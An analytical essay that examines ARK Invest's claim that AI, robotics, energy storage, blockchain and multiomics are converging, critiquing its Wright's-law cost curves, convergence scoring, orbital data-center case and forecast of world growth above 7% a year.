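# ARK Invest's thesis that five technology platforms are converging, with AI as the catalyst

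## What ARK counts as an innovation platform

ARK Invest is an American investment manager that focuses on what it calls disruptive innovation. Cathie Wood founded the firm and is its chief executive and chief investment officer. ARK argues that five technologies, which it calls innovation platforms, are getting cheaper and more capable at the same time, and that progress in each speeds up the others, with artificial intelligence contributing the most. The other four are robotics, energy storage, public blockchains (shared ledgers open to anyone, such as Bitcoin's) and multiomics (reading and combining several layers of biological data, such as DNA, RNA and proteins). ARK expects the five to raise world economic growth from roughly 3% a year, the average of the past 125 years, to more than 7% in the second half of the 2020s.

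ARK makes this case every year in a research report called Big Ideas. The series began in 2017, according to ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2020* (2020), and reached its tenth edition in January 2026. Much of the broad argument comes from Brett Winton, the firm's chief futurist, who previously worked with Wood at the asset manager AllianceBernstein. ARK also sells funds built on the thesis, so it has a financial interest in investors believing it.

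### Three criteria and a cost curve

Winton (2019), in *Disruptive Innovation*, uses "innovation platform" interchangeably with "general purpose technology", the economists' term for a technology that changes production across the whole economy, as steam power and electricity did. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the concept in 1995. Winton takes three criteria from a 2005 handbook chapter by the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau: the technology's cost falls dramatically, it affects many industries and places, and people can build further innovations on top of it. ARK has kept these criteria, and Winton goes through them again in *Big Ideas Great Acceleration*, a talk on the 2026 edition.

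None of the criteria comes with a threshold, but for cost ARK does have a quantitative rule. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright found in aircraft manufacturing in 1936, holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

Here C(n) is the cost of the nth unit and b sets the steepness, so each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). For lithium-ion battery cells, ARK put the decline at 18% per doubling, which makes b about 0.29. Suppose cells cost $100 per kilowatt-hour when cumulative world production reaches 1 million kilowatt-hours. At 2 million the cost is $82, at 4 million about $67, and at 8 million about $55.

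The formula does not include time. A new product can double its cumulative output in months where an old one needs decades, so young technologies with large markets ahead of them look especially good on this measure. But to predict a price for a particular year, ARK has to forecast sales, which themselves depend on the price. ARK has also applied the law to the inflation-adjusted cost per horsepower of Ford cars from 1903 to 2018, and claims in a heading that it forecast car costs accurately for more than a century. ARK drew that curve in 2019 through costs it already knew, so the good fit is some evidence for the law, but weaker evidence than an accurate forecast would be.

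### The technologies under each platform

ARK sorted 14 technologies into the five platforms in 2019. It still counted 14 in 2024, but counted 15 in 2026. The table compares the 2019 list with Winton's (2026) list in *ARK Big Ideas 2026*.

| Platform | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Neural networks, mobile connected devices, cloud computing, internet of things | Neural networks, intelligent devices, next-generation cloud |
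| Robotics | Adaptive robotics, 3D printing, reusable rockets | Humanoid robots, specialized robots, reusable rockets |
| Energy storage | Battery systems, autonomous mobility | Advanced batteries, autonomous mobility, distributed energy generation |
| Blockchain | Blockchain, frictionless value transfer | Cryptocurrencies, smart contracts, digital wallets |
| DNA sequencing, later multiomics | Sequencing, gene editing, immunotherapy | Multiomic technology, programmable biology, precision therapies |

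Neural networks are the learning software behind current AI, and smart contracts are blockchain programs that carry out agreements automatically. Programmable biology covers the design and synthesis of new biological structures.

Some of ARK's placements look odd. It puts autonomous vehicles under energy storage, reasoning that cheap batteries and electric drivetrains make a driverless taxi cheap to run. That is true, but the software that drives the car is AI and the car is a robot. In 2019, Winton listed autonomous mobility under energy storage in his table but discussed driverless taxis in his passage on robotics. ARK also puts reusable rockets under robotics, and *Big Ideas 2026* justifies this by calling them "the world's largest robots". Solar panels and small nuclear reactors count toward energy storage too, although they generate electricity and do not store it. These placements hardly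 matter to anyone interested in the single technologies, but they do affect ARK's rankings of whole platforms, because moving driverless cars to another platform would change the totals.

ARK has also renamed the biological platform. It used "DNA sequencing" in 2019 and "multiomic sequencing" in its 2024 white paper *Platforms Of Innovation*, and now mostly uses "multiomics". Winton's 2019 case relied on the cost of sequencing DNA, which he said had dropped more than a million-fold in 15 years. The newer label also covers RNA, proteins and digital health data, whose costs won't necessarily fall at the same rate.

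### The 2019 attempt to measure the wave

In the 2019 paper, Winton tried to compare these technologies with those of the past. He used nine works of economic history to score 16 older technologies from 1 to 10, based on how many authors accept each as a general purpose technology. Steam and electricity got 10. The internal combustion engine, computers and the Internet got 6, railways 4, the automobile 3, and the airplane and mass production 1. He rated the telegraph (3) and the telephone (5) himself.

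Winton then read the scores as a measure of size, which is questionable. A 6 for the Internet means that about six authors in ten would put it in the category. It doesn't measure how much the Internet raised productivity. Winton acknowledges in a footnote that reading the scores this way is an assumption.

Next he gave every technology the same productivity curve, 35 years long, in five phases of about seven years, each the length of a business cycle. For the first seven years the technology drags productivity down, because firms have to scrap old equipment and invest at low returns. His example is electrification. Early factory owners swapped the central steam engine for an electric motor and kept the belts and the shaft, and the large gains came only with factories laid out from scratch for electric power. Over the next 14 years productivity accelerates, and over the last 14 the effect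 fades as the technology matures. The total effect in year t is then a weighted sum:

A(t) = Σ sᵢ × f(t − tᵢ)

where sᵢ is a technology's score, tᵢ the year of its commercial introduction and f the common curve.

Historians have not yet judged today's technologies, so Winton guessed what future historians will think. He gave blockchain 7, the highest score on the list. Neural networks and adaptive robotics got 6, the same as the Internet, and autonomous mobility and sequencing got 5. No single AI technology ranked first, but the four entries under AI total 12 points, against 11 for DNA sequencing and 9 for blockchain. Winton acknowledged that 6 might be too low for neural networks. By 2026 ARK Invest expected neural networks to prove "more momentous than electrification", which had scored 10, and AI ranked clearly first in its newer convergence scores.

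The combined estimate for the five platforms was a wave three times as high as any in history, with peak productivity about nine years away, around 2028.

Most of that result comes from the inputs. The 14 current technologies have 48 points in total, 45 of them for technologies that ARK dates to between 2004 and 2015. The older list has 62 points spread over more than two centuries, and its densest stretch, from the telephone in 1880 to electricity in 1894, has 18. Adding up identical curves that start on those dates produces a record wave regardless of what the technologies go on to do. The timing also comes mostly from the inputs. Winton likened 2019 to 1975 for computers, which he dates to 1965, so his curve peaks about 19 years after introduction, and his highest-scoring technologies date from 2004 to 2012. He dates autonomous mobility to 2007, when no driverless taxi carried paying passengers.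 A later starting date would delay its peak by the same number of years.

### Blockchain in, quantum computing out

Blockchain, which scored highest in 2019, is the hardest of the five platforms to reconcile with ARK's criteria. The criterion it meets best is serving as a base for other innovations. People have used blockchains to build lending and trading services and stablecoins, tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar. Winton and his colleagues put stablecoin transactions at $3.5 trillion in December 2025.

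Blockchain's spread across industries is less clear. All three blockchain chapters of the 2026 edition (Bitcoin, tokenized assets and decentralized finance) are about finance. In 2019, Winton noted that many economists refuse to count the telegraph and the telephone because only one sector uses them. He included both by adopting a looser framework, which accepts a narrow technology if every industry deploys it. Blockchain would need the same allowance, but not every industry deploys it yet. Tokenized assets, which are ordinary assets such as Treasury bonds in blockchain form, tripled in 2025 to $19 billion. ARK thinks they could pass $11 trillion by 2030, nearly 600 times the 2025 figure.

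In the headings of its 2026 slides, ARK announces falling costs for AI inference (running a trained model), multiomic data, rocket launches, solar power and batteries, but it announces none in the headings of the blockchain chapters. ARK has predicted since 2019 that the cost of executing contracts will collapse, but this prediction is not a cost curve like the one for battery cells.

ARK was much stricter with quantum computing. Quantum computers use qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and this allows shortcuts on certain problems, such as breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of internet encryption. Winton objects that Google has doubled its number of qubits only once in more than four years, despite billions in research spending across the field. If qubits keep doubling every four years while error rates fall, he expects quantum computers to break RSA-2048 in 2063. Doubling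 every three years gives 2054, and every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, gives 2044. He concludes that quantum computing is unlikely to be disruptive for another 20 to 40 years. He also says "not yet" to fusion power.

Those dates came into doubt within the year. In March, Google researchers found that breaking the elliptic-curve cryptography behind Bitcoin may take less computing power than in many earlier estimates, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Paper Warns Crypto on Quantum Risk Ahead of 2029 Timeline* (2026). In October, the quantum company Alice & Bob estimated that 22,593 of its "cat" qubits, which suppress one type of error in the hardware itself, could break RSA-2048 in three days, according to Ivezic (2026), in *Alice & Bob*. In a prominent earlier estimate, the researcher Craig Gidney put the number at about a million qubits of a more conventional kind.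 The difference is between five and six doublings, or about 11 years on Winton's fastest schedule. We can't simply take 11 years off 2044, because the two kinds of qubit are not interchangeable and one may be much harder to mass-produce. But Winton's three cases, as he describes them, vary only how fast the machines improve, and in 2026 estimates of the computing power needed also fell.

Quantum computers are still far from able to break Bitcoin's cryptography. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) reports a calculation on 70 logical (error-corrected) qubits that would have taken ordinary supercomputers years. *Bitcoin And Quantum Computing* (Bansal, Honzik and Puell, 2026), which ARK published with the bitcoin company Unchained, estimates that breaking the cryptography would take at least 2,330 logical qubits and tens of millions to billions of operations,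 where the best demonstrations have managed hundreds. The low estimates may also be too optimistic about the hardware. *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that Gidney's estimate assumes every qubit on the chip works.

The paper by Bansal and colleagues also raises doubts about Winton's reasoning. He calls codebreaking the "big meaningful application" and uses it to estimate when quantum computing will matter. They expect quantum computers to become commercially useful in chemistry and materials research well before they can break codes. About 100 logical qubits would be enough, provided these can run thousands of steps or more in sequence, compared with about 65 now. If they are right, codebreaking is the wrong milestone. ARK's exclusion of quantum computing probably still holds under its own criteria, because in March 2026 ordinary computers did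 every commercially useful job better and no quantum company made a profit. But the claim that nothing will happen for 20 to 40 years looks much weaker.

### Other lists, and an old objection

Other organizations can draw up quite different lists. The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025) has eight domains: artificial intelligence, omni computing (roughly, computing spread over clouds, networks and devices), engineering biology, robotics, advanced materials, spatial intelligence, quantum and next-generation energy. The second edition, *Technology Convergence* (2026), has the same eight. Four of ARK's five platforms have a rough counterpart among them, but blockchain does not. The Forum also includes quantum, which is not one of ARK's platforms.

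ARK and the Forum disagree over quantum mostly because they have different purposes. The Forum grades technologies in four stages, from "genesis" to "commodity", and looks for promising pairings of mature technologies with early ones, so its scheme has room for an unfinished technology. ARK is looking for investments, and Winton says a payoff in 2044 does not interest him as an investor. This difference in purpose does not explain the disagreement over blockchain, which the Forum could have included at any of its four stages. Its omission suggests that ARK's choice of blockchain is far from obvious, though it is not an argument against blockchain.

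In a 2008 paper, the economic historian Alexander Field asked whether economic history needs general purpose technologies at all. According to Winton, Field objects that the criteria are too ambiguous to be informative. Winton grants that they "present challenges" but suggests that the problem may be the scarcity of historical examples rather than the theory. Sixteen candidates in two centuries is a small sample, but historians who look at the same 16 agree on only two of them, and that disagreement comes from the definition. A loose definition is a bigger problem for ARK than for a historian. Winton himself estimates that a breakthrough on the scale of the internal combustion engine has arrived about every two decades, yet his 2019 list has three of at least that size within seven years. The present may be that exceptional, but criteria this loose could produce the same list in an ordinary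 period.

Winton names two more weaknesses: economists have trouble measuring how these technologies affect productivity, and a single curve cannot fit technologies that spread at different speeds. He defends the single curve as conservative because ARK's models show adoption getting faster. That defense works only for technologies that people adopt, and the curve does not allow for one that stalls. *Big Ideas 2020* gave 3D printing its own chapter as "an underestimated technology", but it is no longer among ARK's 15 technologies of 2026.

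## How ARK measures convergence and why it puts AI at the centre

ARK's three criteria apply to one technology at a time. Its thesis also depends on the technologies speeding one another up, which ARK calls convergence. In ARK's 2024 white paper, Winton defines it as "the process by which discrete technological capabilities coalesce and catalyze new ones".

ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) illustrates convergence with robotaxis. Better AI lets a driverless car use fewer and cheaper sensors, and an electric drivetrain cuts its operating cost from $0.31 to $0.12 a mile. Together, these advances allow a robotaxi service to grow. As it grows, motors, power electronics and sensors get cheaper along their learning curves, and general-purpose robots need the same parts.

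### How the scores work

ARK measures convergence by scoring the links between technologies. It scores the effect of AI on robots separately from the effect of robots on AI, so 14 technologies have 14 × 13 = 182 possible links. A score of s means that progress in one technology could multiply the market value of the other by 10^s. A score of 1 means a tenfold increase, 0.3 means a doubling, and 0 means no effect.

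ARK then calculates a technology's catalyst importance by adding up the scores for its effect on the others, and its sensitivity by adding up the scores for their effect on it. The table shows both totals from ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2023*.

| Technology | Catalyst importance | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Digital wallets | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Advanced batteries | 1.6 | 0.5 |
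| Autonomous mobility | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Cryptocurrencies | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Multiomic technologies | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Intelligent devices | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Next-generation cloud | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Reusable rockets | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Smart contracts | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Precision therapies | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Programmable biology | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3D printing | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Adaptive robotics | 0.3 | 1.6 |

The columns add up to 16.4 and 16.5. They should be equal, because they count the same links from opposite ends, and rounding explains the difference.

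Neural networks have the highest catalyst score, 4.3, more than twice that of any other technology. Spread evenly over the other 13 technologies, that is 0.33 each, so neural networks would roughly double the potential value of each one (10^0.33 ≈ 2.1). Autonomous mobility has the highest sensitivity score, 2.2. That whole score applies to one technology, so if the scores simply add, its potential market value rises about 158-fold (10^2.2).

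Adding scores means multiplying effects, which is only right if the effects are independent. For robotaxis, they may not be. Suppose the market is worth 1 with neither good AI nor cheap batteries, still 1 with only one of them, and 10 with both. Someone who already has the batteries would give AI a score of 1, because adding it raises the market tenfold. Someone who already has the AI would give batteries a score of 1 for the same reason. The scores add up to 2, which implies a hundredfold increase, but the market has grown only tenfold. Adding scores is most likely to exaggerate growth when technologies need each other, as converging technologies are supposed to.

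The catalyst totals ignore the size of the market each catalyst affects. Raising a $10 billion market tenfold adds $90 billion and scores 1, while doubling a $1 trillion market adds $1 trillion and scores 0.3. Neural networks could therefore top the ranking without adding the most dollars. ARK is also inconsistent about what it is measuring. Its notes refer to "market value", but its sensitivity chart is labelled "addressable market", which means the sales a product could in principle reach. These measures are not interchangeable, because two technologies with equal sales can have very different market values.

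The scores are judgments, which ARK describes as subject to its own views and to change. We can check the addition, but it's hard to think of an observation that would show a link deserved 0.8 rather than 0.3, since nobody will be able to divide the value of a robotaxi company in 2030 between its batteries and its software. Digital wallets rank second, ahead of batteries, which shows how much the scores depend on the analysts' outlook. In 2024 ARK imagined wallets becoming outlets for everything from ride-hailing to e-commerce, and a safe place for health records, but it listed this among its possibilities for 2040.

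ARK also links the scores to "super-exponential" growth, meaning growth faster than any exponential, but the scores can't show that. A score of 1, reached over the eight years from the end of 2022 to 2030, amounts to about 33% extra growth a year, which then stops. Super-exponential growth would require the technologies to keep raising one another's growth rates.

### The argument for AI

ARK argues that AI is the main catalyst because it is an input to every other platform, it is improving fastest, and the other platforms supply it with data, power and demand in return.

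Winton calls AI "feed stock into all of these innovation platforms". This accurately describes where people can use AI, because software that learns from data can be tried wherever there is data. But a widely used input isn't necessarily what limits progress. A robotaxi operator also needs vehicles, depots and permits, and if it is waiting for a permit, a better neural network won't put more cars on the road. The World Economic Forum (2026) similarly argues that technology combinations have to be coordinated, and that organizing people, data and workflows is critical to making them work at scale. ARK's scores give the potential gain but leave out how long this coordination takes.

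The premise about speed is better supported. In 2023 ARK Invest estimated that AI training costs were falling by 70% a year. Training a model to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, cost $4.6 million that year and $450,000 in 2022. AI training costs clearly fell faster than the cost of satellite bandwidth, which the same report says became 7,500 times cheaper over 19 years, a fall of about 37% a year. In 2024 ARK Invest added a chart of forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. The expected wait for general AI had shrunk from an average of 80 years before GPT-3 to 8 years by January 2024. The change is better evidence of forecasters' surprise than of economic effects, but it is consistent with the premise.

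The premise about returns looked modest in 2023. Neural networks received 1.2, about 16-fold, which put them in the middle of the table. ARK drew the link from driverless-car data back to neural networks as a thin line. By 2026, ARK was calling energy storage and distributed energy "critical enablers" of new data centers. iShares' *2026 Thematic mid-year update* (2026) likewise reports that rising demand for AI computing is exposing bottlenecks in power and critical materials. iShares is independent of ARK, but it is not disinterested because it also sells thematic funds.

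This last premise supports ARK's case for convergence more than its case for AI as the center. If AI is short of electricity, a cheaper battery or solar panel may now help AI more than AI helps batteries. Together, the three premises make it likely that AI contributes more to the other platforms than any of them contributes to the rest, but we can't infer from them whether a typical contribution is 10%, a doubling or a tenfold increase.

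### Evidence for the four links

ARK's best evidence for a link from AI to another platform comes from DNA sequencing. ARK Invest recounts that in 2021 Google researchers applied transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to data from a PacBio machine that reads long stretches of DNA. PacBio had designed the machine without this step. By 2022 the neural networks had cut reading errors by 59% and increased the usable data from each run, which lowered the cost of sequencing a genome. PacBio then planned to build AI hardware into its next machine and to offer a high-quality long-read genome for under $1,000.

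Here the cause is clear and somebody measured the effect, but they measured errors, while ARK's scores are about market value. Sequencing can get much better while the companies that sell it make little money, because competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers. ARK's newer claim is much larger. In 2026 it expected AI systems running automated laboratories to make drug discovery, development and clinical trials much cheaper. Software may find a candidate drug faster, but researchers running a trial still have to wait to see what happens to the patients. Outside ARK, the World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Is Redefining Competitive Advantage* (2026) describes two years of research on converging technologies, with case studies in healthcare and life sciences. The research covered both AI and engineering biology, which supports pairing them but doesn't support any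 particular score.

For robotics, ARK compared two systems. One from 2021 succeeded at 72% of tasks it had seen before and 19% of new ones. A 2022 system built on a transformer succeeded at 97% and 76%. The improvement on new tasks matters most, because a robot that needs separate training for every job is of little use outside a factory. ARK labels the older system a robot "without AI language model architecture", but it also ran on an older type of neural network. The comparison therefore shows that better AI makes better robots, as ARK's thesis requires. It doesn't show what such a robot costs or how long it runs before it breaks down, and the results are four years old. In mid-2026 iShares saw new robotic capabilities emerging that may affect daily life, and the Forum's case studies include manufacturing. I would rank this link close behind sequencing.

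AI's link to energy storage is harder to judge because ARK counts robotaxis as part of that platform. AI plainly matters to driverless cars. In 2024, ARK compared a Waymo vehicle, which had 5 lidars (laser distance sensors), 29 cameras, 6 radars and 8 ultrasonic sensors, with a Tesla, which had 9 cameras, and argued that advanced AI allows Tesla to use fewer sensors. By January 2026, ARK was reporting that robotaxis were starting to gain share in ride-hailing. This evidence concerns autonomous mobility and doesn't show that AI improves batteries.

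AI affects batteries through demand. Data centers need power, which increases orders for storage, and by Wright's law more production lowers costs. The bottlenecks iShares describes work against this for a while, since scarce materials get more expensive when demand jumps. So AI's link to storage is plausible but indirect, while its link to driverless cars is strong.

AI's link to public blockchains is the weakest. ARK expects AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to pay for things with stablecoins under smart contracts. In 2026 ARK wrote only that this "could" support a global digital monetary system. iShares is just as tentative, writing that AI and digital assets "may reinforce each other". The Forum, the only source here that has no fund to sell, does not include blockchains in its eight domains.

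An agent can also pay by card or bank transfer, so a boom in shopping by AI agents need not help stablecoins. ARK would have to show that agents prefer stablecoins, perhaps because they make very small payments cheaper. ARK Invest (2026) also suggests that patients could release multiomic data through digital wallets, that neural networks could learn from the data, and that this could speed up cures for rare diseases. Research biobanks already collect such data without a blockchain wallet, so this example has the same gap. Yet smart contracts had the second-highest sensitivity in 2023, at 2.0, or a hundredfold. Some of that came from technologies other than AI, but the total is very large for a group of links with so little evidence.

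### Network density

ARK combines all the scores into one number, which it calls network density or Convergence Network Strength. It is the total strength of the links as a percentage of the most that a fully connected network could have:

D = 100 × (sum of all scores) / (theoretical maximum)

According to ARK Invest, density rose 20% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. These relative increases compound to 62%. The scale on ARK's chart ends at 40, so the network is still less than half as dense as it could be.

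Because the scores are logarithms, a 62% rise in them means a larger rise in the multiples they represent. In the 2023 table the average technology had a sensitivity of about 1.2, or roughly 15-fold. If every score rose by 62%, with the same technologies and the same maximum, the average would be 1.9, or almost 80-fold. The number measures how much ARK's analysts expect the technologies to help one another in future, and it goes up whenever the analysts think of a new link. The rise therefore doesn't show that the technologies helped one another 62% more in 2025 than in 2023.

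Density can also rise when ARK edits its list of technologies. In 2023, 3D printing gave 0.3 and received 0.8, which made it one of the least connected technologies. Removing it takes 1.1 off the total but also cuts the number of possible links from 182 to 156. If the maximum is proportional to the number of possible links, density rises by about 9% even though the links between the remaining technologies are unchanged. ARK dropped 3D printing and made other changes to the list between 2024 and 2026. Unless it recalculated the earlier years with the new list, some of the 62% rise may come from these changes.

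The World Economic Forum instead backs its four-stage grading with expert interviews, workshops and case studies. This method doesn't produce a headline growth rate, but it starts from what companies have already done.

### Data centers in orbit

The best test of ARK's method is the link between AI and reusable rockets, which hardly existed when ARK began scoring. In 2023, reusable rockets had the lowest sensitivity score, 0.2, which meant that progress in the other 13 technologies combined could raise the market value of rockets about 1.6-fold. In January 2026, ARK wrote that AI alone could increase demand for rockets 60-fold.

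The 0.2 refers to market value, whereas the 60 comes from Winton's comparison of the mass rockets would have to lift for AI with the mass ARK had previously expected SpaceX to lift for Starlink, its satellite internet network. The AI scenario assumes 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit. Revenue wouldn't rise in proportion to mass, because the plan depends on cheaper launches. In ARK Invest's *Reusable Rockets*, the analyst Sam Korus puts the cost of reaching orbit at just under $1,000 per kilogram, down from over $15,000, and thinks SpaceX's new Starship rocket could bring it close to $100. If prices follow costs, launching 60 times the mass at a tenth of the price would bring in 6 times the revenue. That corresponds to a score of about 0.8, which is four times the 2023 score but far below the 1.8 that corresponds to a 60-fold increase.

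ARK starts with the limits on building data centers on the ground. They need land, permits and power, which in parts of the United States means gas turbines and a pipeline. A satellite runs on solar power and needs no land. ARK Invest estimates that computing in orbit costs about 30% more per token (the small chunks of text that language models process) than on the ground at today's launch costs, but would cost about 25% less at the launch costs it projects. If those launch costs are $1,000 and $100 per kilogram, and total cost changes linearly between them, computing in orbit would cost the same as on the ground at about $500 per kilogram.

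The exact starting cost makes little difference. In May 2026 Winton put the current cost at around $700, according to Business Observer's *Big ideas percolate at St. Pete tech events*. That figure moves break-even to about $370, so launch costs still have to fall by roughly half before orbit is competitive, and by much more before it is clearly cheaper. SpaceX has already made a larger cut than that. Satellites also need large panels because they can get rid of heat only by radiating it, and no technician is there to replace a failed chip. ARK gains if investors accept the idea, since it listed SpaceX among the holdings of its Venture Fund in September 2026.

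The idea of using rockets to put cloud computing in orbit probably explains at least part of the recent rise in two of ARK's measures, density and the strength of robotics as a catalyst. Winton dates the idea to the second half of 2025. ARK names rockets first among that year's new developments, and robotics grew more than any other platform as a catalyst in the same year. In 2023 the three robotics technologies had a combined catalyst score of only 1.2, the lowest of the five platforms. ARK classes rockets as robots, so their new role counts towards robotics. It also adds to density twice, because AI creates demand for rockets and rockets supply computing to AI. Better robot arms and humanoids may have contributed to the rise too. ARK itself doesn't yet consider orbital computing competitive at current launch costs.

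The credit would have gone elsewhere under a different grouping. ARK Invest defended its grouping in 2023 by claiming that the five platforms emerge "organically" from the network of scores, but Winton had already named the same five in May 2019. The network could still have confirmed the older grouping if people who didn't know it had scored the links and the same five clusters had appeared, but the scores came from ARK, which had drawn up the platforms. Even in ARK's scores, some of the strongest links cross platform boundaries. In 2023 its example of a tenfold link ran from neural networks to autonomous mobility, which it classes under energy storage, and in 2026 its main new link for rockets ran to the cloud, which it classes under AI.

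## From convergence to growth above 7% a year

ARK forecasts world economic growth separately from its convergence scores, which concern market values. In the 2026 edition, Winton forecasts that real world GDP will grow 7.3% a year, compared with the 3.1% forecast by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). World output would take about 33 years to grow tenfold at ARK's rate and about 75 years at the IMF's.

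Winton's chart places both figures at 2030, but people at ARK describe the higher one in two ways. In ARK Invest's *Big Ideas 2026 Overview* (2026), Wood expects growth to accelerate "towards the 7% plus range by 2030", which sounds like the growth rate at the end of the decade. Krasnova, reporting for the investment news site Oninvest, also reads it that way. But Winton expects the world to "average more than 7% real growth" over the second half of the decade. Over five years, the world economy would grow by 42% at a constant 7.3% a year, by 31% if the rate climbed steadily from 3.1% to 7.3%, and by 16% at the IMF's rate.

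ARK also forecasts nominal growth (before removing inflation) of 9% a year to 2030, which fits both readings. It implies inflation of about 1.6% if 7.3% is the average and 3.2% if it is the final rate. The average is the better reading, because Winton wrote the chapter and ARK Invest's *Technology Could Cause A Transformational Acceleration In Economic Growth* (2024) had already forecast 7% "on average".

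In 2024, though, ARK had seven years left until the end of 2030. Two years of ordinary growth followed by five at 7.3% would leave the world economy about 6% smaller in 2030 than seven years at 7%. ARK has kept its forecast growth rate about the same but postponed the acceleration. The IMF also cut its 2026 world growth forecast by 0.2 percentage points in spring 2026, according to *What will growth look like in the new economy?* (2026).

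ARK has two arguments for 7%, one from history and one from the technologies themselves.

### A curve through two thousand years

ARK Invest argues from history that growth has jumped with each technological era, so another jump is due. Its 2024 newsletter measured each era by how long output would take to grow tenfold. The last column gives these times as yearly growth rates.

| Era | Technologies ARK credits | Years to grow tenfold | Growth a year |
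|---|---|---|---|
| AD 1 to 1000 | Waterwheel, concrete | 16,500 | 0.01% |
| To 1500 | Heavy plow, better food protection | 1,600 | 0.14% |
| Enlightenment and first industrial revolution | Steam engine | 720 | 0.32% |
| Second industrial revolution | Railroad, telephone, electricity, combustion engine | 150 | 1.5% |
| Late 20th and early 21st centuries | Chips, personal computers, internet | 65 | 3.6% |

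ARK plotted these times against the number of years left until 2050, using a logarithmic scale, and fitted a line. On logarithmic scales, a straight line corresponds to a formula like this:

g(t) = A / (T − t)^k

Here g is the growth rate, t is the year, T is the end date, and A and k come from the fit. Growth goes to infinity as t approaches T, so the choice of T largely determines when the acceleration happens. ARK chose 2050 because it gave the best fit. The newsletter admits that the scaling of the axis is "doing a lot of the work" and that slight changes could move the date.

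The simplest curve of this kind, with k = 1 and 3% growth in 2000, gives 7.5% growth in 2030 if its end date is 2050, 5.3% if it is 2070, and 4.3% if it is 2100. Measurements of output in the year 500 are much too rough to determine which end date is right. In 2026 ARK labelled the axis in years until 2030 instead. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so a line fitted on it can't determine growth in 2030 itself.

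ARK has also merged the two most recent eras in the table, which weakens its argument. Wood now compares 0.6% growth over the 400 years before 1900 with 3% over the 125 years since. In the table, growth more than doubles between the age of electricity and the age of the computer, so a further jump looks like part of a pattern. But if growth has averaged 3% since 1900, chips, personal computers and the internet arrived without any lasting jump in world growth. ARK wrote in 2024 that the consensus forecast implied "a rendition of the dark ages", but that forecast is close to the average of the past 125 years.

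The economist Benjamin Jones raises a more general objection in *Comments on "Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, his review of a 2021 report by the researcher Tom Davidson that considered growth of 30% a year. The report described growth as accelerating more or less smoothly through history. Jones replies that the same evidence also fits a single step, from close to zero before the 19th century to about 3% after it. He also objects to reasoning from ratios. Nobody knows whether ancient growth was 0.3% or 0.03%, so it could have risen tenfold or a hundredfold since then, but we can be much more confident that it rose by about 3 percentage points.

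Wood calls ARK's forecast "conservative" because it needs the growth rate to rise only two-and-a-half-fold, whereas the last rise was fivefold. In percentage points, however, the last rise was 2.4 and ARK's would be 4.2. That is larger than any rise on record, but not absurdly so, and Jones's objection is much more damaging to a forecast of 30%. Davidson replies that an economist in 1600 could have used the same objection to rule out 3% growth, and would have been wrong. His reply is fair, but it shows only that a jump is possible and gives no reason to expect one before 2030.

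ARK's other historical model, Winton's 2019 productivity curve, even suggests a delay, because it starts with about seven years of drag. In 2024, ARK still assumed an initial period of negative impact. On the 2019 curve, a household robot that goes on sale in 2027 would hold growth back until about 2034.

### Four ways to add to GDP

ARK's second argument builds growth up from the technologies. Winton describes four channels and uses robotaxis to illustrate them:

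- Companies invest more, for example in fleets of driverless cars.
- The investment earns a higher return, because a robotaxi covers about eight times the distance of a private car.
- Unpaid activity becomes paid. Americans do driving worth more than $4 trillion a year at ordinary wages, and GDP leaves it out because nobody pays them. A robotaxi fare is part of GDP.
- People get time back, which they can use for paid work.

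Only the first channel, investment, has its own estimate in the growth forecast. Winton estimates that investment alone could add 1.9 percentage points to yearly growth, out of the 4.2-point gap between ARK's forecast and the IMF's. The comparison is approximate because the Japanese edition gives the 1.9 points as an average over the next ten years, while ARK's 7.3% forecast runs to 2030.

Wood thinks spending on the new technologies is now around 3% to 4% of GDP and expects it to reach 12%. Even if those 8 extra points were in place from the start, each extra dollar invested would have to produce about 24 cents of additional output a year (1.9 ÷ 8) to add the 1.9 points. That is a high return, especially on computer chips, which need replacing within a few years, and it would have to be higher still if the spending built up gradually. The investment boom also raises GDP directly while companies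 are building, but this contribution to growth stops once investment levels off.

The extra investment may also crowd out other projects, since a data center needs electricians and turbines that someone else may want. Winton argues that large technology companies are now spending cash that used to sit idle on their balance sheets. But companies keep their cash in bank deposits and bonds, so other people have been borrowing and spending much of it.

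Winton attributes the remaining 2.3 points to higher returns and to other innovations that start to affect growth, but doesn't say how much comes from each. ARK's worked examples for robots and robotaxis are therefore the best guide to what has to happen.

### The robot at home

Winton estimates that upkeep of the average American owner-occupied home is worth about $68,000 a year. Only $2,600 of it appears in GDP, as payments to cleaners, electricians and others. The owners do the rest themselves. A humanoid robot would change this by adding $62,000 a year to GDP:

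| Contribution | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Price of the robot, spread over five years | 20,000 |
| Running costs for work the owner used to pay for | 3,600 |
| Owner's freed time, with half of it going to paid work | 31,000 |
| Running costs for work that nobody did before | 7,100 |

With a robot in each of 90 million homes, US GDP would rise by almost $6 trillion, or about 20%. If 80% of those homes get one within five years, Winton expects US growth to rise from 2–3% a year to 5–6%. That is consistent with the GDP estimate, since 72 million robots would add about $4.5 trillion, or 15% of a $30 trillion economy, which is nearly 3 points a year over five years.

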